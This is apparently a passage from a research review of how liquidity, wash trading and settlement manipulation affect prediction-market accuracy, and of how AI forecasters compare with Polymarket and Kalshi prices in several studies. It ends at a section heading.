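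Faking volume is cheaper still when contracts cost a fraction of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's 2024 presidential election had the fifth most contracts traded in Polymarket's history, at 326.5 million. These were worth only $2.6 million, and Sirolly and colleagues classified 98.5% of the trading as fake. A benchmark that ranked markets by contracts traded would have treated this one as among the most liquid.

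Counting traders instead of contracts doesn't solve the problem. One group that Sirolly and colleagues identified had 43,011 wallets, most of which each made or lost less than $4 in total. Mancino and colleagues' ranking by dollars, transactions and wallets together is harder to manipulate than any one of these measures, but a large enough group of wallets can inflate all three.

Most wash traders have no interest in the price. Polymarket had no trading fees during the period studied, and many people expected it to reward active users with a new cryptocurrency, so they traded with themselves to look active. Their trades can still distort a baseline that uses the last trade price. In a market on a football award, two linked wallets traded at a YES price of 5.1% and 76 seconds later at 1.6%, with no other trades in between. Both prices probably lay inside a wide spread, and neither was anyone's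 forecast. Such trades also make a neglected market look recently updated, so a filter based on the time of the last trade won't catch its stale price.

Sirolly and colleagues suggest relying more on open interest, the value of contracts still outstanding. Traders can fake it by buying both YES and NO, but their money then stays locked up, so $10,000 of fake open interest requires $10,000 of capital. Trading fees also help. A 0.1% fee on each trade in the jobs market would have cost about $92, nearly the entire stake.

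### Contracts that settle on a price

Traders cannot easily change the outcome of most contracts. Contracts on the price of an asset are an exception, because traders can move that price by trading the asset. On February 12, 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examines what happened after the launch.

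Suppose a trader holds 10,000 contracts that pay if Bitcoin rises, and the price is just below its starting level with a few seconds left. The trader buys Bitcoin on a large exchange such as Binance, which lifts the price above that level, and the contracts pay $10,000 instead of nothing. This can work even if the contracts settle on an average across many exchanges, because traders who exploit price differences keep the exchanges closely aligned, so a price rise on the largest one spreads to the others. The trader then loses a little on the Bitcoin as its price falls back.

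Dai and colleagues found that after the launch, net buying or selling on Binance in the final ten seconds of each window was about 50% larger than before. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was priced near even, when a small push could decide the result. In those windows, about a quarter of the price move reversed within ten seconds, which would not happen if the trades reflected real news. For Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract, which settled in the same way, net buying or selling rose by only 7% and the price move did not reverse.

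Dai and colleagues then labelled the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600, as manipulated. In these windows, when late trading went against a side that had been priced at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They also identified 821 wallets as likely manipulators. Over two months, these wallets together made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

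Dai and colleagues selected these wallets by their gains in those windows, so the profit figures will include some lucky traders. The timing of the trades and their reversal are better evidence, since neither depends on who made money.

The paper's first version appeared in June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it in July. On August 7 Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much as before. The late surges largely disappeared, and the remaining ones no longer changed who won. Wallets flagged by the same method in the 79 days before the switch made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during that time and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Wallets flagged because they were lucky would have stopped winning even under the old rule, so this drop overstates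 the effect of the new one, but luck does not explain why most of the surges disappeared.

A better price would not protect a benchmark from this kind of manipulation, because the manipulation changed the outcome itself. A model that correctly gave one side a 95% chance of winning a window would have received a Brier score of 0.90 whenever a push reversed the result. Testing AI forecasters on five-minute Bitcoin contracts from before August 2026 partly tests whether they foresaw the manipulation.

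## How accurate market prices are at different levels of liquidity

A thin market's price can be noisy, stale or manipulated, but measuring how much less accurate it is than a busy market's price requires comparing both with outcomes. A proper test would record each market's spread and depth when the price is read, then compare the accuracy of prices on equally hard questions after they resolve. Researchers have mostly used cruder measures of liquidity, such as the total traded over a market's life, the size of individual trades, or the exchange that lists the contract.

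*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) came closest to the proper test. It sorted purchases on Polymarket by how much money traders had spent in the same market in earlier months, an amount that could also be known on a benchmark's forecast date. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared groups of Kalshi contests that attracted very different amounts of money during the 2024 US election. *Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) compared whole exchanges during the same campaign, and *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) compared trades of different sizes. The table lists their results with those of three other sources.

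| Source and sample | Measure of liquidity | When the price was read | Measure of accuracy | Result, from least to most liquid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe: Polymarket, 2022–2026 | Money traded in earlier months, in four equal groups | Any time before resolution | Return on contracts bought below $0.10 (0 is ideal) | −4.1%, −6.5%, −4.2%, −28.7% |
| Mancino and colleagues: 679 of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets | Lifetime dollars, transactions and wallets combined | 7 days before resolution | Average distance between price and outcome | 0.179 for the lower three quarters, 0.084 for the top quarter |
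| Asterisk: Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly 2024–2026 | Lifetime volume | 90, 30 and 7 days before resolution | Brier score and calibration error | Better with volume, but only in markets lasting 90 days or more |
| *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*: Manifold yes/no markets | Lifetime volume in play money | 3 days after opening, halfway, and 3 days before resolution | Brier score relative to a constant forecast | Better up to about 10,000 units, then flat or worse |
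| Crane and Strumpf: Kalshi, 2024 election | Total traded: House $0.24m, Senate $10m, states $48m, national race $168m | Daily over the last month (House: last 6 days) | Edge of a poll-based model over Kalshi | +0.049, −0.004, −0.012, −0.067 |
| Clinton and Huang: over 2,500 political markets, 2024 | Exchange: PredictIt, Kalshi, Polymarket | Eve of the election | Share of markets that got the outcome right | 93%, 78%, 67% |
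| Le: political trades on Kalshi, 2021–2025 | Contracts per trade: 1, 2–10, 11–100, over 100 | Any time before closing | Calibration slope (1 is ideal) | 1.19, 1.22, 1.37, 1.74 |

More liquidity went with better accuracy in four rows and with worse accuracy in three. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measured accuracy and which questions they included.

### Accuracy by volume

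On Manifold, markets with very little trading were barely better than a constant guess. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* measures this with a skill score,

1 − Brier score / (r × (1 − r)),

where r is the share of questions in the group that resolved yes. A score of 0 means that the prices did no better than quoting r every time, and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 0 at the lowest volumes. Most of the improvement came with the first 1,000 units of play money, and markets with 10,000 units were only a little better than those with 1,000. At about $10 per 1,000 units, these are tiny sums.

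The post uses a market's lifetime volume even when it scores the price on the third day, when most of that trading may not have happened yet. It therefore doesn't show that 1,000 units of trading make a price reliable. Interest in a question could both bring its market to 1,000 units later and improve its opening price.

An article in Asterisk made a similar comparison on the real-money exchanges, excluding sports, cryptocurrency prices and other categories that its author considered useless to decision-makers. Among markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more volume were more accurate. For shorter markets, the article reports no statistically significant relation between volume and accuracy at 30 or 7 days before resolution. It gives no effect sizes, so a modest relation could have gone undetected. The author, who runs a company that sells AI forecasts,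 suggests that entertaining topics may attract less-informed traders, or that a few people may account for most of the volume.

Mancino and colleagues grouped their 679 markets by activity and by whether the price a week before resolution was within 0.25 of the outcome. Combining their groups gives an average miss of 0.084 for the most active quarter and 0.179 for the rest. The less active three quarters are still among Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets, so this compares busy markets with very busy ones.

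The gap probably reflects how uncertain the questions were more than how accurate the prices were. If an event's true chance is q, even a perfect forecast misses the outcome by 2q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.02 for a 1% event and 0.50 for a coin toss. In the most active quarter, 152 of 171 markets missed by an average of only 0.026, so their prices were already near 0 or 1. An exchange can achieve an average miss this small by listing popular questions whose answers are nearly settled.

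Weighting markets by the money traded in them gives the opposite impression. Markets that missed by more than 0.25 made up 24% of the sample but 32% of the money traded, because they included the two largest contracts on the 2024 presidential election. A week before the vote, the contract on a Donald Trump victory was priced at 0.667, so it missed by 0.333, but one election is not enough to conclude that this was a bad price.

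### The 2024 election by exchange

Clinton and Huang's result attracted attention because PredictIt, the smallest exchange, did best. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, while Polymarket allowed nearly unlimited bets. Clinton and Huang examined the last five weeks of the campaign, when people traded more than $2 billion. The revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?* specifies that the percentages cover all political markets active on the eve of the election, and that a market counts as correct if it predicted the outcome better than chance. For a yes/no contract, this means a price above $0.50 if the event happened, or below $0.50 if it didn't.

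That measure depends heavily on the mix of questions. If a price p is exactly right, it is on the correct side of $0.50 with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. An exchange with perfect prices would get 67% of its markets right if they were all priced at 33% or 67%, and 93% if they were all at 7% or 93%. Splitting a question into many contracts also raises the figure. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* mentions contracts on a party winning by 6% to 7%. If ten such ranges cover every possible result and each costs $0.10, nine of the ten prices will be on the right side even if traders know nothing about the election.

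A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that accuracy should mean calibration. Clinton replied that the paper was "not really about accuracy at all". Clinton sees its main finding as that exchanges priced the same contracts differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. On Polymarket, 58% of national presidential markets showed negative serial correlation, meaning a rise one day tended to reverse the next. Clinton and Huang interpret this as overreaction and noise. Prices bouncing between bid and ask would produce the same pattern in lightly traded contracts.

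When two exchanges price the same event differently, the gap gives a minimum for the market error, even if the outcome is unknown. From October 7 to election day, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's, according to Crane and Strumpf. At least one exchange was therefore off by 1.2 points or more on average. An error of 1.2 points adds only about 0.0001 to a Brier score, but the real errors may have been larger, since both exchanges could have been wrong in the same direction.

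#### One race, many forecasters

The order of the exchanges reverses when they are ranked by Brier score. Crane and Strumpf, whose trading data came from Kalshi, report scores of 0.166 for Polymarket, 0.185 for Kalshi and 0.219 for PredictIt on the national race. Three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. These averages cover 30 days but only one outcome, so they rank forecasters by the probability they gave the eventual winner. A steady forecast of 57% for an event that happens scores 0.185, the same as Kalshi. If the true chance was 50%, PredictIt was the most accurate of the three exchanges, with an average price of 53%.

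Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* shows that one election is weak evidence about which forecasts were accurate. Before the vote, real-money markets gave Trump about a 60% chance of winning, while Metaculus, Manifold and the forecaster Nate Silver gave him about 50%. The blog's author had been 90% confident that the 50% forecasts were right. Trump's victory was 1.2 times as likely if the markets were right, so the odds in favor of the 50% forecasts should fall from 9 to 1 to 7.5 to 1, or 88%. Trump also won all seven battleground states, but this adds little evidence because their results were closely linked.

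PredictIt and Kalshi were close on the few other contests that both listed. PredictIt scored 0.193 to Kalshi's 0.182 in Georgia and Wisconsin, and 0.119 to 0.117 in the Arizona and Ohio Senate races. These figures don't support a large advantage for either the small exchange or the big one.

#### The House races

The House of Representatives contracts offer a better test of thin trading, because FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model forecast the same races. Kalshi opened markets on 24 districts six days before the election, and people traded $236,000 in total, or just under $10,000 per district. Kalshi scored 0.241, little better than a constant 50% forecast, while the model scored 0.192. Kalshi did better than the model in only four districts. In the 19 Senate races, where people traded about $530,000 per race, Kalshi scored 0.090 and the model 0.094.

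The model's edge of 0.049 in the House races is more than twice that of the leading AI system on ForecastBench's market questions. A forecaster's expected edge cannot exceed e², the square of the market's typical error, so an edge of 0.049 would imply a typical error of at least 22 points. Part of the edge is probably luck, because the six daily scores for each district share one outcome and polling errors tend to run in the same direction across districts. Crane and Strumpf accept that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from "a bad week". Polymarket listed sixteen of the districts and did no better than Kalshi on them, scoring 0.229 to Kalshi's 0.223.

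They also calculated the return for a trader who bought one contract each day on whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast. The trader would have earned 58 cents per dollar staked in the House races and 5 cents in the Senate races, but lost 92 cents per dollar in the national race. They cite an earlier finding by Sethi and colleagues that some statistical models beat the market in less visible races.

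Heavy trading did not give market prices a clear advantage over a statistical model in the 2020 presidential election. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) compares the two in thirteen battleground states and reports nearly identical Brier scores, with the market scoring 0.1539. Daily volume was about a thousand times higher at the end of the period than at the start, and the paper suggests that the inflow of money may have distorted prices.

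### Long-shot bias and the amount traded

Long-shot bias means that contracts on unlikely events tend to cost more than they are worth, and contracts on likely events tend to cost less. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe measured it in about 561 million purchases in Polymarket markets that had resolved by March 2026. They compared each price with the payout, as if every buyer had held the contract until the market resolved. Purchases below $0.10 lost 19.3% of the money spent on them, and purchases at $0.90 or more earned 0.83%.

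The bias also appeared in heavily traded markets. As the table shows, the quarter of purchases with the most previous trading had the largest losses on long shots. It also had the largest gain on favourites, at 1.27%, compared with 0.32% to 0.49% in the other three quarters. This test avoids the problem of later volume because it counts only money traded in earlier months.

The 28.7% loss is weaker evidence than it looks because it weights purchases by dollars, so a few large events can dominate it. The 95% interval for the overall loss of 19.3% runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts, such as all candidates in one election, and gave each group equal weight, long shots earned 4.1%. Results also varied by topic. Long shots in politics lost 46% of the money spent on them, while those in sports gained 18%, though the interval for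 sports is too wide to rule out a large loss.

Percentage returns also make errors in probability look larger than they are. Averaged over all contracts bought below $0.10, prices were 0.23 percentage points too high. Together with the 19.3% loss on these contracts, that implies an average price of about 1.2 cents. Among favourites in the most-traded quarter, a return of 1.27% means that prices were about 1.1 to 1.3 points too low, which adds less than 0.0002 to a Brier score. Long-shot bias can therefore cost bettors a large share of their stakes while barely affecting a benchmark's baseline, unless individual prices have much larger errors that cancel in the average.

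Part of the measured long-shot bias comes from the bid-ask spread. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe gave every market equal weight, buyers of long shots who accepted a seller's offer lost 31.2%, while those who posted their own offer lost 3.5%. Suppose a contract is worth $0.04, with a bid of $0.03 and an ask of $0.05. The midpoint is correct, but a buyer at the ask loses 20% on average and a buyer at the bid gains 33%. If most trades are purchases at the ask, studies that use trade prices will find more long-shot bias than studies that use midpoints. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe report that Bürgi, Deng and Whelan also found long-shot bias on Kalshi and modelled how it differs between traders who post offers and traders who accept them.

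To explain why busier markets would have more bias, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe point to a model in which odds depend only on the share of money bet on each side. The same share is stronger evidence for the favourite when there are more independent bettors, but the odds stay the same. The model fits betting pools better than it fits Polymarket. Le notes that explanations based on pooled odds do not apply to exchanges with order books, where a trader who sees the mistake can bet against it at the current price.

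In a 2008 study of contracts on the exchange TradeSports, the economist Paul Tetlock found that greater liquidity did not bring prices closer to outcomes and was sometimes associated with larger gaps between them.

### Calibration by topic and time to resolution

Le measured calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, using a regression with the form

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price.

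Prices are calibrated when a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b above 1 means prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. Kalshi's slope was 1.83 for political contracts two days to a week before closing and 0.69 for weather markets in their last hour. If a = 0, a price of 70% corresponds to an actual frequency of about 83% in the first case and about 64% in the second.

| Topic on Kalshi | Median trades per market | Average calibration error | Slope 12–24 hours before closing | Slope 2–7 days before | Slope over a month before |
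|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 127 | 0.117 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 76 | 0.008 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 74 | 0.016 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 60 | 0.022 | 0.89 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 38 | 0.016 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 0.007 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

The average calibration error is the typical gap between the price and how often the event happened, with trades sorted into ten price groups. The topic with the most trades per market had the worst calibration, and the one with the fewest had the best. The number of trades matters less here than the subject. Traders can compare a contract on tonight's Bitcoin price with the current price, but no public data determine the odds of a close election a week ahead.

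Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%, with an average slope of 1.45. The exact size of the bias is uncertain because many political contracts depend on the same few events. Grouping trades by event made Le's standard errors about fifty times larger, and roughly half of the variation in Kalshi's slopes was estimation noise.

Political prices were poorly calibrated, but their Brier score of 0.119 was the lowest of the six topics because they separated likely events from unlikely ones better than prices on the other topics did. Le attributes 0.024 of that score to miscalibration, so a forecaster who moved every political price the right distance away from 50% could have reached about 0.095 without knowing anything else about the events. That gain is slightly larger than the leading system's edge on ForecastBench, but it assumes that the forecaster knew the size of the bias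 in advance.

Large trades were associated with worse calibration in Kalshi's political markets. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because people with better information should bet more. The pattern held in all nine time periods before closing. It was weaker on Polymarket, where the difference in slope was 0.21 with an interval from −0.31 to 1.12, and absent in Kalshi's sports markets. Trade size is also a doubtful measure of liquidity, because one person can buy 5,000 contracts in an otherwise empty market.

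#### Long horizons

Across topics, Kalshi's average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. The interest that traders forgo on long-dated contracts would have this effect. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) proposes dividing each price by an estimated discount for the time remaining, then testing its calibration. It also warns that in long-dated markets with little trading, midpoints may be stale or come from wide spreads. Comparing thin and busy markets can therefore make an effect of the time to closing look like an effect of liquidity.

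Calibration does not always improve as a market nears closing. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined 23 million trades on Kalshi's sports markets and found good calibration in the middle of a contract's life but sharp departures from it near the end. Parlays, which pay only if several separate bets all win, cost more than the product of the individual prices, even when those prices were well calibrated. The excess grew with the number of bets. A benchmark therefore cannot assume that a combined contract is as accurate as its parts.

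Averaging can hide such differences in weather contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that long shots in weather markets lost 25% with equal weight on each market but gained 25% with equal weight on each dollar. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that a pooled figure mixes cheap contracts on extreme temperatures with expensive ones on the expected range, and prices recorded days ahead with prices recorded hours ahead.

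### What clouds the relation

#### Volume that follows the news

Lifetime volume includes trading after the price was read, and the same news can both increase trading and make the earlier price look wrong. Suppose 200 equally liquid markets are all priced at 10% a week before resolution, and every price is exactly right. Twenty of the events then happen. The news brings in traders, and those twenty markets end with $1 million in volume, while the other 180 end with $50,000. Sorting by lifetime volume gives a Brier score of 0.81 for the busy markets and 0.01 for the quiet ones, although their prices were equally good.

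Two of Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets fit this pattern. A week before the deadline, a contract on a US strike on Iran by February 28 traded at 17%, and one on Ali Khamenei's removal by the same date traded at 2%. Both events happened. Mancino and colleagues do not report when the money arrived, but a contract priced at 2% would normally attract far more trading once the event began to look possible.

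The opposite distortion is also possible. If the decisive news breaks before the price is read, it attracts traders and moves the price close to the right answer, so heavy trading appears to make prices more accurate. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe avoided both errors by counting only trading from before the price was read. Fake volume, which is common in some of Polymarket's largest markets, makes any measure based on past trading less reliable, although they excluded purchases by wallets that traded mostly with a few partners.

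#### Difficulty

Even without this problem, differences in difficulty affect a raw Brier score much more than market error does. Moving from questions with a true chance of 10% to questions with a true chance of 30% adds 0.12 to the score, about twenty times as much as a market error of 7.5 points. A study that sorts markets by volume without adjusting for difficulty will therefore mostly measure which kinds of questions attract money. Asterisk tried to reduce this problem by following similar markets on one exchange over time. Crane and Strumpf's comparison with poll-based models handles it better, because it scores the models and the markets on the same questions.

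Qin and Yang found that Polymarket markets had worse Brier scores when their order flow was more "toxic", meaning that market makers tended to trade with people who knew more than they did. Such trading might make prices less accurate by driving market makers away, but it is also likely when important news is still to come, and prices are less accurate then anyway. The correlation does not show which of these explains the worse scores.

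#### Position limits

PredictIt's $850 position limit could make its prices more or less accurate. Nechepurenko suggests that limits protect accuracy by preventing one rich trader from dominating the price, though he cautions that the exchanges differ in many other ways. At one point in 2024, a single French trader held more than 20% of Polymarket's contracts on a Trump victory, according to DL News.

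Crane and Strumpf argue that betting limits prevent well-informed traders from correcting everyone else. In PredictIt's 2016 presidential market, registered Democrats put 36% of their contracts on Trump and registered Republicans put 58%, so traders' loyalties affected their bets. On Kalshi in 2024, traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their positions were unrelated to the politics of their neighbourhoods. If this group set the price, a market's accuracy depends on whether a few well-funded traders trade in it, which neither the number of traders nor the volume measures directly. Crane and Strumpf's evidence on prices is weaker than their evidence on traders, since it comes from one election in which the exchanges without limits gave the winner a higher probability.

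#### Play money and polls

Play-money markets and polls may also be accurate with little at stake. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in a prediction market or submit probabilities on the same 261 geopolitical questions. The market price was more accurate than the simple average of the submitted probabilities. It was less accurate than a poll of people working in teams when the average gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and was pushed away from 50%. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, when a market has had the least time to attract trades.

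Manifold's and Polymarket's published scores can't provide such a matched comparison, because they cover different questions and use prices from different dates. Bet sizes aren't directly comparable either, because a 1,000-unit bet on Manifold costs about as much as lunch but may represent a month of careful trading by someone who cares about their ranking.

#### Cause and effect

Liquidity attracts traders who improve the price, but a good question with plenty of public evidence attracts both traders and market makers, so liquid markets could be more accurate for either reason. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two effects. Exchanges add markets to their market-maker and incentive programmes at different times, so a researcher could compare the same market before and after it joins, and compare both periods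 with similar markets that have not joined. Dalen expects joining to improve forecasts less than it improves trading costs. So far the design has only been tried on simulated data, which cannot show whether that expectation is right.

### The range over which liquidity matters

The evidence that liquidity affects accuracy is strongest among the least liquid markets. Manifold's least-traded markets had almost no skill, and Kalshi's House contracts, with under $10,000 each, were clearly less accurate than a poll-based model. Senate contracts, with about $530,000 each, roughly matched the same model. Prices in that election therefore became competitive with the model somewhere between those amounts, though the House result rests on 24 related contests and on markets that had been open for less than a week.

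Theory also predicts that accuracy improves quickly as liquidity first increases, then levels off. Under the logarithmic market scoring rule, if research costs a trader $5 and q is 0.30, the largest error not worth correcting adds about 0.021 to the expected Brier score when the depth b is 100, 0.0021 when it is 1,000 and 0.0002 when it is 10,000. The first tenfold increase in depth can improve the Brier score by almost as much as the leading system's edge on ForecastBench. The second can improve it by about a tenth as much, which is hard to detect when questions vary in difficulty.

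Except at the lowest volumes, the topic and the time to resolution predict accuracy better than volume does. On Kalshi, a cryptocurrency contract with 35 trades is likely to be better calibrated than a political contract with several times as many, and Polymarket's most heavily traded markets had more long-shot bias than its quieter ones. Volume may still matter for long-lived markets, where Asterisk found that it was related to accuracy, because these markets have more time to be neglected. None of these studies recorded the spread or the depth of the order book alongside the price, so their results don't show how accurate a market is when it has millions of dollars in past trading but almost no open orders.

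## What AI-against-market comparisons find in thin and in liquid markets

If thin markets have larger pricing errors, an AI system should have a larger edge over them than over liquid ones. Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* comes close to testing this by running one forecasting system on two sets of market questions. The system beat the price on a set of 76 questions from ForecastBench's mixture of markets and polls, but lost to it on a set of 1,610 questions from markets that had passed a trading filter. Yang and colleagues compared 23 language models with Kalshi's prices on Prophet Arena. The table gives the Brier scores.

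| Test | Questions | Liquidity rule | Price in the prompt | AI | Market | AI's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridgewater, mixed questions | 76 from ForecastBench's July 2024 round | None beyond the benchmark's preference for active markets | Yes | 0.075 | 0.097 | +0.021 |
| Bridgewater, liquid questions | 1,610 from 322 markets that resolved between April 2 and May 23, 2025 | Open for a week, 5,000 contracts traded | Unclear | 0.126 | 0.111 | −0.015 |
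| Bridgewater, live test | 64 markets that closed by August 26, 2025 | Same filter | No | 0.100 | 0.111 | +0.011 |
| Prophet Arena, best model (GPT-5) | 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before October 11, 2025 | Popular events preferred | Yes | 0.184 | 0.187 | +0.003 |

### Bridgewater's two results

The system's edge was 0.036 lower on the liquid questions than on the mixed ones. Liquidity may explain part of this, but the two tests also differed in other ways.

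On the mixed questions, the system had the market price in its prompt. When the researchers withheld the price and blocked the main prediction market sites, its Brier score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085, which cut its edge over the market to about 0.011. Nearly half of the edge therefore came from starting with the price and adjusting it. Search mattered more than the price. A language model without search scored 0.116, or 0.103 with the price, both worse than the price alone. Where the researchers present the liquid-market result, they don't say whether the system had the price. If it did, it would have scored better by repeating the price.

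The liquid questions were harder. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.110 on the mixed set and 0.132 on the liquid one, and the market price was also less accurate on the liquid set. The added difficulty probably doesn't explain the loss. Dominus sorted ForecastBench forecasts by how far the market price was from 50% and found that the average entrant did best against the market where the price was least certain. The average edge differed by 0.035 between the groups nearest to and farthest from 50%. If the same pattern held in Bridgewater's tests, harder questions would have helped the system against the market.

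The topics and timing of the liquid set may have hurt the AI forecaster. The set covered only politics, economics, finance and AI, leaving out the sports and weather questions common on ForecastBench. Each liquid market also had five forecasts, spread between its opening and its resolution, while the mixed questions all had one forecast date in July 2024. Market prices improve faster than AI forecasts as resolution approaches, so the later dates would have favoured the market.

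The win on mixed questions is less certain than the result on liquid ones. The edge was 0.021 on 76 questions, and chance could account for much of it, because Dominus's 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge on 57 questions from the same ForecastBench round extends about 0.017 either side of the estimate. The liquid set is larger, with 1,610 questions, but these have only 322 separate outcomes.

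Some of the 76 questions may not have had an outcome. As of April 2026, five months after Bridgewater's report appeared, the ForecastBench leaderboard counted only 56 resolved market questions from that round. The researchers therefore probably scored at least 20 questions against a later market price, as ForecastBench's 2024 rules allowed. That would normally help the baseline, which is an earlier price from the same market.

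The researchers also adjusted their system's forecasts, because language models tend to hedge towards 50%. The final step multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by √3, which turns 70% into about 81%. On the 498 questions in the full ForecastBench set, this improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. The researchers adjusted the superforecasters' forecasts in the same way, and the system stayed ahead. They didn't report adjusting the market prices, although Le found that political prices on Kalshi are also too close to 50%.

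Such a correction can change the result of a close comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes an earlier system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The developers had corrected the system's forecasts but not the crowd's. Without the correction, the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

A volume of 5,000 contracts is a low threshold for liquidity, since at $0.05 each they cost only $250. Kalshi's 2024 House markets met it on average, yet their prices forecast little better than a constant 50%. Some of the 322 "liquid" markets may therefore have been thin, in which case the system might do worse than −0.015 against busy markets.

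#### Combining the forecast with the price

A forecast that scores worse than the market price can still improve on that price when the two are averaged. Bridgewater's researchers looked for the weighted average of forecast and price that had the lowest Brier score. On the liquid questions, the best weights were about one third for the system and two thirds for the price. The combination scored 0.106, better than the price at 0.111 and the system at 0.126. On the mixed questions, the best weight for the system was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00, and adding the price did not help.

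The gain of about 0.005 on the liquid questions implies that prices were typically off by at least 7 percentage points, a large error for markets described as liquid, unless the gain came from chance or leaked information. This follows because the expected gain from public evidence cannot exceed the square of the market's error, e².

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports that general-purpose language models added almost no information to the market price over 25 ForecastBench rounds from 2024 to 2026, and that newer models added no more than older ones. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much in the one round that included them. Bridgewater's system did add some information, possibly because it runs ten search agents and a supervisor on each question.

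*Foresight Arena* (2026), a proposal for a benchmark that records forecasts on a blockchain, estimates that an AI agent's edge over high-volume Polymarket prices would be 0.01 to 0.03. It calls this range small because such prices are usually well calibrated. But an edge of that size requires typical market errors of at least 10 to 17 percentage points, far more than one would expect from well-calibrated prices. Bridgewater's negative edge on its liquid set is another reason to expect a smaller edge.

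### Gaps by trading volume in the Delft thesis

*Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets* (Halldórsson, 2026), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared models with the market at several levels of trading. Halldórsson requested daily forecasts from six models on 53 Polymarket markets over 47 days, but lost ten of those days to technical failures. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and two versions of DeepSeek, all well behind today's best. Of the 15,264 forecasts requested, 14,099 had a usable answer and a matching price.

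Halldórsson split the markets into thirds by final trading volume. In the lowest third, the models' Brier scores were slightly worse than the market's, with a median gap between 0.003 and 0.005. In the other two thirds, the median gap was usually above 0.07. The market scored better in all three groups, whether Halldórsson used the first, middle or last forecast.

These results fit the idea that thin prices are easier to match, but the gap between model and market scores may depend more on the models than on the prices. If a market prices an event at 2% and it doesn't happen, a model that forecast 7% has a Brier score 0.0045 worse than the market's. A model that forecast 27% does 0.0725 worse, even though the market price is the same. Halldórsson's figures could therefore mean that models made larger errors on heavily traded questions, or that the quiet markets were about events with obvious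 outcomes.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) supports the first possibility. The study gave six models the text of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, with no search results or prices. On questions that resolved after their training data ended, five of the six models did worse on the most-traded third of markets than on the least-traded third. This pattern did not appear on older questions, which Li and colleagues attribute to models remembering prominent events. Because the study recorded no market prices, it cannot show whether the models beat the market. It does show that a model's own error can grow with trading volume, which would widen the gap between model and market even if all prices were equally accurate.

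Halldórsson's volume measure also includes trading after the forecast date, and each third has only about 18 markets. Averaging the six models left a median gap of 0.072, larger than the 0.030 for the best single model, DeepSeek-R1. Giving the market price half the weight helped, but the combined forecast was still worse than the price alone.

### Prophet Arena's near tie

Of the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight, only OpenAI's GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, 0.184 against the market's 0.187. The other four scored between 0.189 and 0.219. The 95% interval around each score is about ±0.006, twice GPT-5's lead over the market. GPT-5 was also the best of 23 models, and the top scorer in a group that large usually owes part of its lead to luck.

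Every prompt contained Kalshi's prices, so a model could have matched the market by copying them. GPT-5's edge of 0.003 over the market therefore measures how much its changes to those prices helped. The other four highlighted models' changes made their forecasts worse.

The market looked weaker on calibration, with an average calibration error of 0.069 compared with 0.042 for GPT-5. Even the weakest of the highlighted models did better. Thin contracts may be responsible. The 1,367 events contain 72,136 contracts, an average of 53 per event, because a question such as who will win a championship has a contract for every team. Yang and colleagues derive the baseline from the YES and NO prices, scaled to add up to 1. If the only seller of YES on a long shot asks $0.04 and NO costs $1, the baseline is 3.8%, even if the true chance is 0.5%. A model that lowers such prices towards zero improves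 its calibration without using any information about the teams.

### ForecastBench entrants against the price

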